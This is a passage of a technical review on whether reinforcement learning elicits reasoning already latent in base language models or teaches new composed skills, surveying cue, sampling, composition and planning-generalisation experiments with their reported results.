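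This is a good but limited argument for elicitation. It treats each problem separately, as if training could change the answers to one without affecting the others. In a real network, the same parameters produce the answers to every problem, so training on one changes behaviour on others, including problems that never earned a reward. The formula doesn't limit that effect, which is one reason supporters of acquisition test whether models can combine skills in ways that their training did not include.

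A language model also gives every possible text some probability, however small, so no correct answer starts at exactly zero. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, the multiplier would be about $10^{43}$. In practice, the result depends on whether a success turns up among the model's attempts. Many runs also use no KL penalty, so any model that always answers correctly earns the maximum reward, however little it resembles the base model. Training starts from the base model and moves in small steps, which may keep the trained model close to it, but only experiments can show how close.

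### Which habits does training amplify?

Most such experiments use models whose training data are secret. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on open mathematical text and up to three sets of solved problems. Each set had a recognisable format. TinyGSM's solutions were short programs, OpenMathInstruct1's were programs in another style, and OpenMathInstruct2's were ordinary prose. The team then applied reinforcement learning with problems from GSM8K and tracked which format the models used.

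The models quickly settled on one format and largely dropped the others. A 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three formats wrote almost nothing but TinyGSM-style programs by the end of its first pass through the training problems, and its accuracy rose fastest during that shift. Models usually, but not always, settled on the format in which the base model was most accurate. One model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but converged on TinyGSM. With twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model converged on that style instead, although it was less accurate in it, and its overall accuracy suffered. The 1-billion-parameter model settled on prose, which had been its rarest format.

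These results support the idea that reinforcement learning amplifies existing behaviors, but they don't fit the reweighting formula closely. Under the formula, with a small $\beta$, each format should keep roughly the share it had among the base model's correct answers, so a common format that is sometimes correct should remain. In practice, training narrowed the models' output much further. A larger KL penalty preserved some prose answers at about the same accuracy. This narrowing can be a drawback, since Yue and colleagues found that base models catch up with their trained versions when both get many attempts.

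The choice of format doesn't explain all of the improvement either, because a model pretrained only on TinyGSM improved even though it had no other format to drop. Training on GSM8K's school problems also raised 1-billion-parameter models' scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder competition problems. The score rose from 33.4% to 43.6% for a model whose pretraining included TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2, but only from 4.8% to 9.6% for one whose pretraining included solved problems only from TinyGSM. OpenMathInstruct2 contains synthetic problems similar to those in MATH, so the larger gain came in the model that had already trained on similar problems. On recent AIME problems, single-attempt accuracy hardly changed.

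### Better sampling without training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes the base model's likely answers even more likely, a better way of sampling should produce similar gains without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by drawing answers in proportion to $p(y \mid x)^\alpha$ with $\alpha = 4$, so an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The method uses no checker, so it relies on the base model tending to give correct answers higher probability.

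Power sampling sharpens the probabilities of complete answers, whereas lowering a model's "temperature" sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model starts with route A 40% of the time and then always finishes the same way. The other 60% of the time it starts with route B and splits evenly between two endings, so each complete B answer has a probability of 30%. Raising the probabilities of the first step to the fourth power gives A a weight of $0.4^4$ against $0.6^4$ for B, so the model picks A only about 16% of the time. Raising the probabilities of complete answers to the same power gives A a weight of $0.4^4$ against $2 \times 0.3^4$ for B, so the model picks A about 61% of the time. Power sampling thus favours a first step that leads to one probable solution over a step that leads to many less probable ones.

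Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution step by step. Their program writes a stretch of text, picks a random point in what it has written so far, and rewrites everything after that point. It then chooses randomly between the new and old versions, favouring the one with the higher probability. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next stretch. On MATH-500, this takes nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

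With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, power sampling raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 49.6% to 74.8%. Training the same model with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, raised it to 78.5%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the base model with power sampling scored 57.3%, while the GRPO model, which had trained on mathematics, scored 53.7%. The base model evidently had much more ability than ordinary sampling revealed. But low temperature alone raised its MATH-500 accuracy to 69.0%, so most of the gain didn't need the new method. The largest reported advantage over GRPO, nearly 60 points on HumanEval, is weak evidence for elicitation because it involved Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which is not a base model, and GRPO had made that model worse.

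### Two tokens that nearly match reinforcement learning

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found an intervention that takes much less compute. They noticed that when Olmo-3-7B, one of the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 base models, answered MATH-500 problems, half of its correct answers began with a full stop and a blank line, compared with 14% of its wrong ones. The full stop only completed the last sentence of the prompt. They therefore supplied the first tokens themselves and let the model continue, without changing its parameters.

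Their search for good openings doesn't use correct answers. It first collects the 20 one- or two-token openings that the model is most likely to produce on 30 training problems. For each opening, the model writes 16 continuations per problem, and the program measures how much the final answers vary, using Shannon entropy, which is zero if all 16 answers match and four bits if they all differ. The program picks the opening with the lowest average entropy. The method uses agreement as a proxy for correctness because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. For Olmo-3-7B, the selected opening was a full stop and blank line followed by "Okay", which lowered the average entropy from 1.46 bits to 0.44. When the researchers later tested 500 openings against the real answers, only seven did better, the best by 1.1 percentage points.

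The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct. The Allen Institute trained the model in the last column by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT.

| Test | Olmo-3-7B | With the two-token cue | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
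| AMC 2023 (competition) | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 |

The cue made answers longer, but length doesn't explain the gain. Some other openings produced about twice as much text as the cue and scored below the model with no cue. Random words after the blank line gave between 33% and 47% accuracy on MATH-500. An automatic prompt optimiser with access to correct answers produced "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which reached 67.0%, well short of "Okay". Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph brought accuracy to about 70%, but inserting it later lowered accuracy below that of the model with no cue.

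To find out what reinforcement learning had changed, the team then trained Olmo-3-7B themselves, gave the trained and untrained models identical text, and compared their predictions for each next token. The predictions differed most at the first two tokens and very little after that. Training had raised the probability of the cue from 0.14 to 0.65. Next, they had one model write the opening and the other finish the answer. When the trained model opened and the base model continued, accuracy on MATH-500 was 77.7%, slightly above the trained model's 75.1% on its own. When the base model opened and the trained model continued, accuracy was 43.7%, hardly better than the base model's 41.7%. In this run, nearly all of the improvement came from how the answer began.

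That is the strongest evidence so far for elicitation, because almost all of the performance came from the model before fine-tuning. But the evidence comes from training runs that started directly from a base model. Olmo-3-7B-Think, which went through the Allen Institute's full post-training, scores 96.5% on MATH-500, almost 19 points more than the cued base model. Wang and her co-authors accept that longer pipelines may add abilities that a cue can't bring out. They also found no effective cue for Meta's base model Llama-3.1-8B, which scored at most 2% on MATH-500 with the same prompt and any opening they tried.

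### How far an opening goes on harder problems

On AIME, the cue improved Olmo-3-7B only about half as much as reinforcement learning did. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined the rest of the improvement using 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 and a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, whose trained version nearly always begins "Alright, I have this problem". At each token, they compared the most probable choices of the base and trained models. They used the trained model's choice at the roughly 4% of tokens where the two differed, and the base model wrote everything else.

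| What the researchers did | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0 |
| Forced the opening "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top choice wherever the models differed | 14.7 |
| The trained model's choice wherever the models differed | 18.4 |
| Trained model alone | 19.3 |

The opening accounted for 35% of the gain, and the later substitutions accounted for another 56%. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of those substitutions were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2% involved opening or pause words such as "Wait". Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut accuracy to 4.5%, apparently because it interrupted reasoning that was going well.

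Power sampling didn't match the gain from reinforcement learning either. On MATH-500, it improved the three base models that Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested by 2 to 4 points, compared with about 13 for reinforcement learning. It brought no consistent improvement on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. The sampler favours the base model's most probable outputs, so it can't help when the most probable answer is wrong.

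The combined answers averaged over 6,000 tokens, so a 4% change means the trained model contributed about 250 tokens to each. Knowing which word to write at those points could be a substantial skill, and the base model's own top choices there helped much less. Reinforcement learning could therefore still be teaching judgement about what to do next, even if the base model can carry out each step. The experiment doesn't show that this judgement was entirely new, because the base model might have made the same choices on rare occasions.

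Difficulty only partly explains the different results. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B scored 30.0% on AIME 2024 with the cue "Alright," while the trained version scored 26.6%. That training used only MATH problems and lasted only 300 steps, which may have been too short to produce much more than the easy gain.

### Latent reasoning or a recalled kind of document?

The word "okay" contains no advice about mathematics, so its effect must come from training data. In Olmo-3-7B's mid-training data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces begin with "okay". Wang and colleagues tested this connection by replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token mid-training mixture and retraining the model from the same starting point. They then started the retrained model's answers with a full stop, a blank line and "Chicken".

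With this opening, the model scored 2.4% on MATH-500 after mid-training on the original data and 37.2% after mid-training on the edited data, nearly the same as the 38.3% for "Okay". In one case, the model trained on the original data invented a problem about chicken nuggets. The 37.2% and 38.3% scores are low because this mid-training used a tenth of the usual data, and a run on the full amount showed the same effect at higher accuracy. The model still used "chicken" for the bird elsewhere. In a similar experiment, the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data, and the instruction "Think duck duck goose" then worked about as well as "Think step by step".

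These experiments show that a cue can work as a label for a type of document. Consistent with this, 97% of the MATH-500 answers that began with "Okay" contained phrases about checking the work, against 5% of those that began with "To". The model's internal activity after "Okay" also became more similar to its activity on synthetic reasoning traces, whereas "To" moved it towards textbook-style mathematics.

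The cue does make the model recall a genre, as a sceptic could say, but imitating a genre isn't enough to solve a problem. Wang and her co-authors found that another opening, "Problem", moved the model's activity towards a different group of documents about reasoning, yet its overall score was 6.3%. In one example, the model restated the task and listed sensible-looking steps but never calculated anything. The "Okay" answers usually had the right arithmetic as well as the right style. The model could have produced that arithmetic by using a general procedure or by adapting cases it had seen, and the cue experiments don't show which. Kambhampati could therefore accept all of these results and still call the answers approximate retrieval.

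In these experiments, the ability that the cue brings out was present before reinforcement learning, so most of the gain for these models and problems was elicitation. But the ability was latent only in a model that had already trained on reasoning traces written by other models, so the model may have acquired it during mid-training.

However, mid-training can't be the whole source. The researchers found that "Okay" already improved accuracy before mid-training began, and that it still worked after they removed it from the mid-training data. But removing it cut the probability that the model would produce the cue unprompted from 0.15 to about one in two million. A model can thus keep an ability that it almost never shows, and an evaluator who sampled a few hundred of its answers would probably never see one that began with "Okay".

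## The view that training can build new reasoning skills

The evidence for elicitation comes mostly from mathematics, which every base model has already been trained on extensively. To show that training adds an ability, researchers need a task that is new to the model, and several groups have invented such tasks. Most of these tasks test composition, which is the ability to combine two skills learned separately. If a model can learn composition from rewards alone, it could use a small set of basic skills to develop abilities that nobody demonstrated to it.

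### From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 short functions that change a string of characters. For example, one removes the vowels and another merges repeated neighbouring letters. Removing the vowels from "banana" and then merging repeated letters gives "bn", while the opposite order gives "bnn". The functions have meaningless names such as func_16, so a model can't guess what they do.

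The researchers first taught the functions one at a time to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta. They showed the model a function's code, asked for the output on a given string, and kept the correct answers with their reasoning. They then deleted the code from the prompts, so that the model had to recall what each function did, and fine-tuned it on about 116,000 of these examples.

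The next stage was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model only for a correct final string. The model trained on one group of functions and was tested on another, which it had seen only in the earlier stage. A problem's level is the number of functions nested in it. After training on single functions, the model scored about 90% at Level 1, under 25% at Level 2 and close to zero beyond that. Including pairs of functions in the training raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% at Level 3 and from 1% to 15% at Level 4, although no training problem went beyond Level 2.

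Supervised training on the same pairs, using rejection fine-tuning, did much worse than reinforcement learning. In rejection fine-tuning, the model attempts the problems, the researchers keep the correct attempts, and the model learns to reproduce them. After several rounds, accuracy reached 15% at Level 2 and never exceeded 2.6% at Level 3, compared with 64% and 27% for reinforcement learning.

Models trained with reinforcement learning on pairs also made different errors from those trained without it. Yuan and his co-authors had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the answers to Level 3 problems. Without this training, over half of the answers ignored the nesting and over a third misread it. With it, no answer ignored the nesting, and the most common error was misapplying a single function.

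The skill carried over to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. From 95, 14 and 18, a player can make 99 as 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown through SFT solved 17% of three-number problems. Reinforcement learning on string functions alone raised this to 35% when the training included pairs of functions, but only to about 20% when it didn't. A model with the same string training but no Countdown basics failed completely.

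Yuan and colleagues also compared the models over many attempts. At Levels 1 and 2, the starting model caught up, but at Level 5 the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. They call this clear evidence of a new skill, but reweighting can produce the same pattern when successes are rare enough. If training multiplied a success rate of 1 in 100,000 by 148, the chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts would rise from 1% to about 78%. The trained model's success with functions that the reinforcement learning never used is better evidence, because the reweighting formula treats each problem separately and can't account for it.

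Part of the gain may instead have come from reinforcement learning undoing a habit that fine-tuning had caused. Llama's pretraining data surely included a great deal of code with nested function calls, but the 116,000 fine-tuning examples showed the model only single functions, which may have taught it to stop after one. In that case, the model was applying an old ability to compose to its newly learned functions. The Countdown result fits this explanation as well as it fits a new skill.

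### When both skills are present and training still fails

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) ran a smaller version of the experiment and found that knowing the individual operations was often not enough to solve problems that combined them. The task uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Starting from 48213, the sequence F, G, F gives 82134, then 12134, then 21341. Every test problem has two to four operations and uses both F and G. A program checks each intermediate string as well as the last one, so a correct final answer reached through wrong steps gets no credit.

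Qu prepared several checkpoints, or saved versions, of three small language models. Some had learned only F, and others had learned F and G separately. Some then received 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed sequences. Every checkpoint went through the same reinforcement learning, with three runs per checkpoint. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct before and after reinforcement learning.

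| Supervised training beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 mixed examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

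Qwen3-1.7B could carry out F and G perfectly on their own, but it never solved a mixed problem. Reinforcement learning didn't help because the model never produced a complete solution to reward. After 100 mixed examples, it succeeded 6.4% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised that to 45.2%. After 300 examples, it was already succeeding 75.1% of the time.

Gemma fits the general pattern, even though it went from no successes on the test problems to 47.6%. Qu found in the training logs that Gemma had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning, in 64 attempts at each problem. If it solved each of the six just once, that is about 1 success in 21,000 attempts. The test before training used only 9,600 attempts, and at that rate it would have no successes more often than not. Gemma's result therefore suggests that reinforcement learning sometimes needs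 very few initial successes.

Qu uses two measurements to predict what training will do. Full-solution support is how readily the model produces a complete correct solution within a practical number of attempts. Primitive coverage is how reliably it performs the individual steps when someone tells it which step to do, and Qu scores it by the weakest step:

$$\hat{c}(x) = \min_j q_j(x),$$

where $q_j(x)$ is the chance of performing step $j$ of problem $x$ correctly. Together they define three regimes.

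- **Amplification:** the model can do the steps and sometimes solves the whole problem. Reinforcement learning makes success more frequent, with most of the gain at one attempt and little at many.
- **Composition-limited:** the model can do the steps but almost never puts them together. Reinforcement learning can teach the combination if a few attempts succeed. Otherwise the model needs worked examples, easier problems or rewards for partial progress.
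- **Acquisition-limited:** at least one step is missing or unreliable, so the model needs other training first.

On this account, whether reinforcement learning creates abilities is an "ill-posed" question until someone specifies what the model could do beforehand. This helps explain a conflict between two other experiments. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small Qwen model arithmetic with relabelled numbers. When the SFT data included two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. It brought no improvement when the data covered only the separate skills, which *Select and Improve* describes as "in tension" with the string-function result. But the string-function model often solved Level 2 problems given many attempts, so it had successes to learn from.

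Qu's results are much stronger evidence for the importance of full-solution support than for that of primitive coverage. All nine checkpoints that already solved some test problems improved, while eight of the nine that solved none stayed at zero. The models that had learned F and then seen 300 mixed examples still scored about zero on G alone, although they used G correctly in some complete solutions. The coverage measure therefore missed a skill they were using, and Qu concedes that it hasn't yet been shown to improve predictions. Knowing G beforehand did help Qwen3-1.7B learn from examples, since 100 examples gave it some success only if it had already learned both operations.

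The experiment is also very small. The largest model has 1.7 billion parameters, and only 22 sequences of two to four operations use both F and G, so 300 examples can cover all of them. A model could learn 22 routines without learning to compose in general. Much of the new ability also came from SFT, since worked examples alone raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from zero to 75.1%. The failure of rejection fine-tuning on the string functions therefore doesn't reflect a general limit on supervised training.

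### Models whose whole training is known

Nobody outside the companies knows how much practice in composition these models had in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by using generated arithmetic data. In one experiment, their base model had seen only problems with 2 to 10 operations. On new problems of that size, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128, which suggests it made existing ability more reliable. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, also raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20, where the base model had scored close to zero. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42 percentage points. An answer counted only if both its steps and its result were right, so guessing doesn't explain the improvement.

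They describe the useful training problems as those at the model's "edge of competence", and suggest that developers choose problems the model fails in a single attempt but solves when given many, updating the selection as the model improves. Repeating this could take a model far from its starting point, even though each round relies on problems it can already sometimes solve.

Another of their experiments measured how much early exposure a model needs. The base model learned long problems in one kind of story, but only two-operation problems in another. Reinforcement learning then used problems of every length in both kinds. The model failed to extend the skill to the second kind of story when it made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining. When it made up 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems in that kind of story. In a separate comparison with equal total compute, mid-training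 followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, went further by checking every step their model wrote. They pretrained it on an artificial system of rewriting rules. If one rule lets the model replace "ae" with "c" and another lets it replace "bc" with "a", it can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens. Solving the harder problems one rule at a time would have exceeded that limit, so the model needed shortcuts such as going directly from "bae" to "a".

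The pretraining data contained no such shortcuts, and the reward did not check whether a step was valid. The model first became better at applying single rules. Valid shortcuts began to increase after about 5,000 training iterations, and by 12,500 they outnumbered single-rule steps. By the end, the model was mostly reusing shortcuts it had found earlier. It could solve problems from the two hardest groups within 16 attempts, whereas the base model had solved none of the 32 problems tested from those groups, with 1,024 attempts at each.

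Rejection fine-tuning again did worse, and here the researchers could see why. It produced plenty of shortcuts, but most were invalid. If a successful attempt happens to contain a bad step, rejection fine-tuning teaches the model to copy that step too. Reinforcement learning with GRPO also learns from the failures. For $G$ attempts at a problem, $n$ of them successful, its push towards a particular kind of step has the same sign as

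$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n},$$

where $k^+$ and $k^-$ are the numbers of successful and failed attempts that contain the step. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the successes and 9 of the failures. The expression is 0.5 − 0.75, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely, while rejection fine-tuning would reinforce it.

These shortcuts were new to the model, but the harder problems were hard only because of the space limit. The base model knew every rule needed for a longer solution. The training therefore made the solutions more efficient but didn't show that the model could reach answers that those rules couldn't produce.

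Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on logic circuits, using made-up symbols for the operations. SFT taught the model to remove one part of a circuit at a time, and reinforcement learning again required shortcuts. The trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems in four groups of increasing difficulty, within 16 attempts per problem. Its starting version rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also learned to simplify "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X, which is valid because the bracketed part is always false. Neither stage had demonstrated or required that shortcut, yet the model used it correctly in 7 of 9 test circuits. X and Y stood for arbitrary expressions, so the model can't have memorised particular strings. However, a model of this size was probably trained on Boolean algebra during pretraining, so the new symbols may not have hidden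 the subject completely.

### Practising skills together or apart

If composition is a separate skill, practising the parts alone shouldn't be enough to learn it. In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning brought models above 69% on many individual skills, but in almost all cases they failed at problems that required two of those skills together. Yuan and colleagues attribute such failures to training that gives no incentive to compose, and their own results with single functions support this explanation.

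Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, propose an explanation of what composed practice adds. They divide reasoning into skills, such as substituting a value, and routing, which means deciding which earlier result to use next. Worked solutions contain both, but usually in the same familiar arrangements, so a model can imitate them without learning that the pieces are separable. Reinforcement learning makes the model try variations, and the reward reveals which choices matter. Suppose a particular choice appears in a share $p$ of attempts and raises the chance of success by $\Delta$. If the overall success rate is $s$, the choice's share among successful attempts is higher than $p$ by

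$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{s}.$$

Suppose a choice appears in 1% of attempts, and attempts succeed 50% of the time with it and 10% without it. The choice then appears in about 4.8% of the successes. Training on those successes makes it more common, so the next round starts from a higher share. If the choice never appears in attempts ($p = 0$), its share of the successes is also zero. This happened with Qwen3-1.7B, which had learned F and G but never combined them.

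Kong's team tested the theory with the same kind of string functions. They left one skill or routing pattern out of the reinforcement learning data and then tried to fill the gap. Training on the missing piece alone did not help, but training on composed problems that used it did. Training on composed problems also made the model as accurate on single functions as training on those functions directly. They got the best results when SFT examples covered every piece and reinforcement learning concentrated on new combinations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that training on composed tasks improves the individual skills, but that training on individual skills doesn't reliably improve performance on composed tasks.

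Some evidence suggests that this works outside artificial tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that solving one requires the answer to the other. After reinforcement learning on such pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69.4% of problems made by joining three, compared with 40.3% after training on the ordinary problems. A 30-billion-parameter model improved from 58.5% to 78.4%. Since both models already solved many of the triples without training on joined problems, these gains could be mostly amplification.

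Some combinations are also harder to learn than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each Countdown solution as a tree showing which calculations feed into which. Reinforcement learning helped models with tree shapes that were absent from training, but they learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones. They remained unreliable on right-heavy trees, even when those trees had no more layers than the others. If a model had learned one general way to combine steps, its reliability should not differ this way between left-heavy and right-heavy trees.

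### Skills that may come too late

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* and *Primitives and Paths*, SFT taught the models the basic skills after pretraining. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, warns that some skills may be hard to add so late. He trained 64 models from scratch, with up to 8 billion parameters and mostly on 1 trillion tokens of web text. He gave them what he considers about the simplest possible two-step question. Three sentences state people's birth years, and three more each say that a new person was born in the same year as one of those people. The model has to give the birth year of one of the new people.

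Random guessing would be right a third of the time, and no model reliably did better. The largest Transformers (the usual design for language models) reached about 50% when the prompt contained no unrelated text, but lost most of that advantage when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of it. He recommends including reasoning examples early in pretraining, so that the model's internal states develop for reasoning while it acquires knowledge and don't have to change afterwards.

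The 64 runs show that ordinary pretraining can fail to teach a very basic skill. They leave open whether later training can teach it, because he tested the models before any post-training. The 1% threshold in the story experiment supports his advice about early exposure. But mid-training worked in that experiment, and 100 mixed examples worked with Qwen3-1.7B, which suggests that late examples can be enough for simple skills. A reasoning trace might also help, because first writing down whose birth year is needed turns a two-step question into two one-step questions.

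### Does a new combination count as a new ability?

Yuan and colleagues define new skills as "novel reasoning strategies" that solve previously unsolvable problems by combining existing capabilities. Most human learning also combines existing abilities. A child who can multiply, subtract and copy digits still has to learn long division, even though it consists of those steps. A supporter of elicitation can object that if the model already had all the parts, training only put them to use, but by that standard almost nothing that anyone learns after early childhood would be a new ability.

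Not every new combination of skills should count as a new skill, though. A model that can add will produce sums it has never seen, but each sum is not a new skill. A more reasonable test is whether the model had to learn the combination itself. Qwen3-1.7B did have to learn it, because it performed both operations perfectly but failed all 9,600 attempts to use them together. Training with worked examples and rewards later added the ability to combine them, which the separate skills had not provided.

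Gemma is harder to classify. Before training, it could already solve mixed problems about once in 21,000 attempts, far more often than by blind guessing, since the checker required every intermediate string to be right. In a strict sense, training elicited an ability Gemma already had. But an ability that succeeds this rarely is useless in practice, so any claim that a model already had a skill needs to specify how many attempts the model is allowed. With a limit of a few thousand, Gemma acquired the skill through training.

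Neither classification shows whether the model learned a general procedure, and Kambhampati could still call the new combinations retrieval. The string functions are a better test of generality than the 22 sequences of F and G, because the model composed functions that it had never practised together. If it applied each function correctly 90% of the time and made no other mistakes, it would solve about 73% of Level 3 problems and 59% of Level 5 problems. It actually solved about 30% of Level 3 problems and a few per cent of Level 5 problems. Functions that double or repeat the string probably account for some of the shortfall, because they make later steps longer and easier to get wrong. The model had learned to follow nested instructions well beyond the depth it had practised, but not reliably.

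## Whether models fine-tuned on plans can plan in new domains

The simplest way to teach a language model to plan is to have a conventional planner solve thousands of problems and then fine-tune the model on the solutions. Vishal Pallagani and colleagues did this in 2022 with a model called Plansformer, and other groups soon reported near-perfect scores. Kambhampati had accepted that fine-tuning could produce such gains, but he called them retrieval. A good score on new problems from a familiar domain can't show whether the model is planning or retrieving, so the more informative experiments test a fine-tuned model in a domain absent from its fine-tuning data.

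### What the near-perfect scores measured

Bohnet, Nova and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported some of the best early results in *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024). They generated 28,000 Blocksworld problems with 3 to 7 blocks, used a planner to find the shortest plans, and fine-tuned a small Gemini model on about 25,500 of the solved problems. The fine-tuned model solved 96.3% of held-out problems. Without fine-tuning, the same model solved 12.4% when given 70 worked examples in the prompt. In Logistics, a fine-tuned model solved 99.8% of problems with one or two packages.

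Bohnet and his co-authors chose to study only in-domain generalization, meaning new problems in the same environment, and not renamed problems or new environments. Even within an environment, accuracy depended heavily on the size of the training problems. The model trained on 3 to 7 blocks solved 34.2% of problems with 8 to 20 blocks, whereas a model trained on problems of that size solved 67.0%. In Logistics, the model trained on one or two packages solved only 10.8% of problems with three to five.

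Held-out problems from the training domain can be easier than they sound. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) reports fine-tuning Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on Blocksworld problems with 3 to 5 blocks. Most versions solved 97% to 100% of held-out problems. Before trimming, one of the data sets contained 1,013 different goals, exactly the number of situations possible with three, four or five blocks, counting those in which the hand holds one. A new problem from the same source could therefore only be a new pairing of a familiar start with a familiar goal. The model still had to find a route between them, but every situation along the way was familiar too.

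### Ten familiar domains and two new ones

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) directly tested transfer between domains in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*. They generated 4,000 problems in each of ten domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, solved them with a conventional planner called Probe, confirmed every plan with VAL, and discarded duplicates. Each of the 40,000 examples contained the PDDL domain file, the problem file and the plan. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80% of the examples and used the rest for validation.

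After three passes through the data, the model produced valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems in the ten domains. The researchers then gave it 250 problems from each of two other competition domains, Rover and Briefcase, and it solved none of the 500. Its true success rate on such problems is therefore very probably below 1%. The prompt contained the complete rules of the new domain, just as a conventional planner's input would, so the model had the information it needed.

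The researchers trained three variants to find out what the model depended on.

- **Anonymised names.** They replaced the names of actions, facts and objects with symbols such as a_0, p_3 and o_7, and chose new symbols for every problem. The share of renamed examples rose gradually during training, and every test problem had anonymised names too.
- **Compact format.** They removed the step numbers, brackets and end marker from the plans, so that "00100: (move truck1 depot1 depot2) END" became "move truck1 depot1 depot2". A program restored the full format before VAL checked the plan.
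- **Checker reward.** They took the compact-format model after one pass, when it solved 51.9% of problems, and continued with reinforcement learning. The model wrote three plans per problem. A valid plan earned 1, a plan that ran but missed the goal earned 0.1, an illegal action cost 0.1, and a syntax error earned nothing.

The table gives the valid plan rate for each version, in per cent.

| Domain | Standard format | Anonymised names | Compact format | Checker reward |
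|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 99 | 96 | 95 | 92 |
| Floor-tile | 100 | 93 | 73 | 80 |
| Blocksworld | 90 | 100 | 4 | 92 |
| Child-snack | 91 | 90 | 95 | 88 |
| Spanner | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Satellite | 16 | 13 | 16 | 34 |
| Maintenance | 98 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| Parking | 56 | 45 | 62 | 14 |
| Transport | 84 | 86 | 88 | 91 |
| Miconic | 95 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| **Average** | **82.9** | **71.4** | **72.2** | **78.1** |
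| Rover and Briefcase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Belcamino and colleagues conclude from the lower averages that the model's competence is closely tied to the surface form of the text. The results in individual domains support that conclusion less strongly. The Maintenance domain accounts for most of the loss from anonymising names, and without it the average falls only from 81.2% to 79.3%. A model that solves every Blocksworld problem under fresh, meaningless names can't be relying on remembered phrases about blocks. It has to work out from the prompt which symbol has which role, although it may do so by recognising one of ten familiar structures.

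The loss from the compact format is also concentrated, in two domains. Blocksworld fell from 90% to 4% and Floor-tile from 100% to 73%, while the other eight domains together improved slightly. Even for Blocksworld, we can't tell how much of the drop the format caused, because each variant was run only once and the standard model's score in that domain was 96% after one pass, 50% after two and 90% after three.

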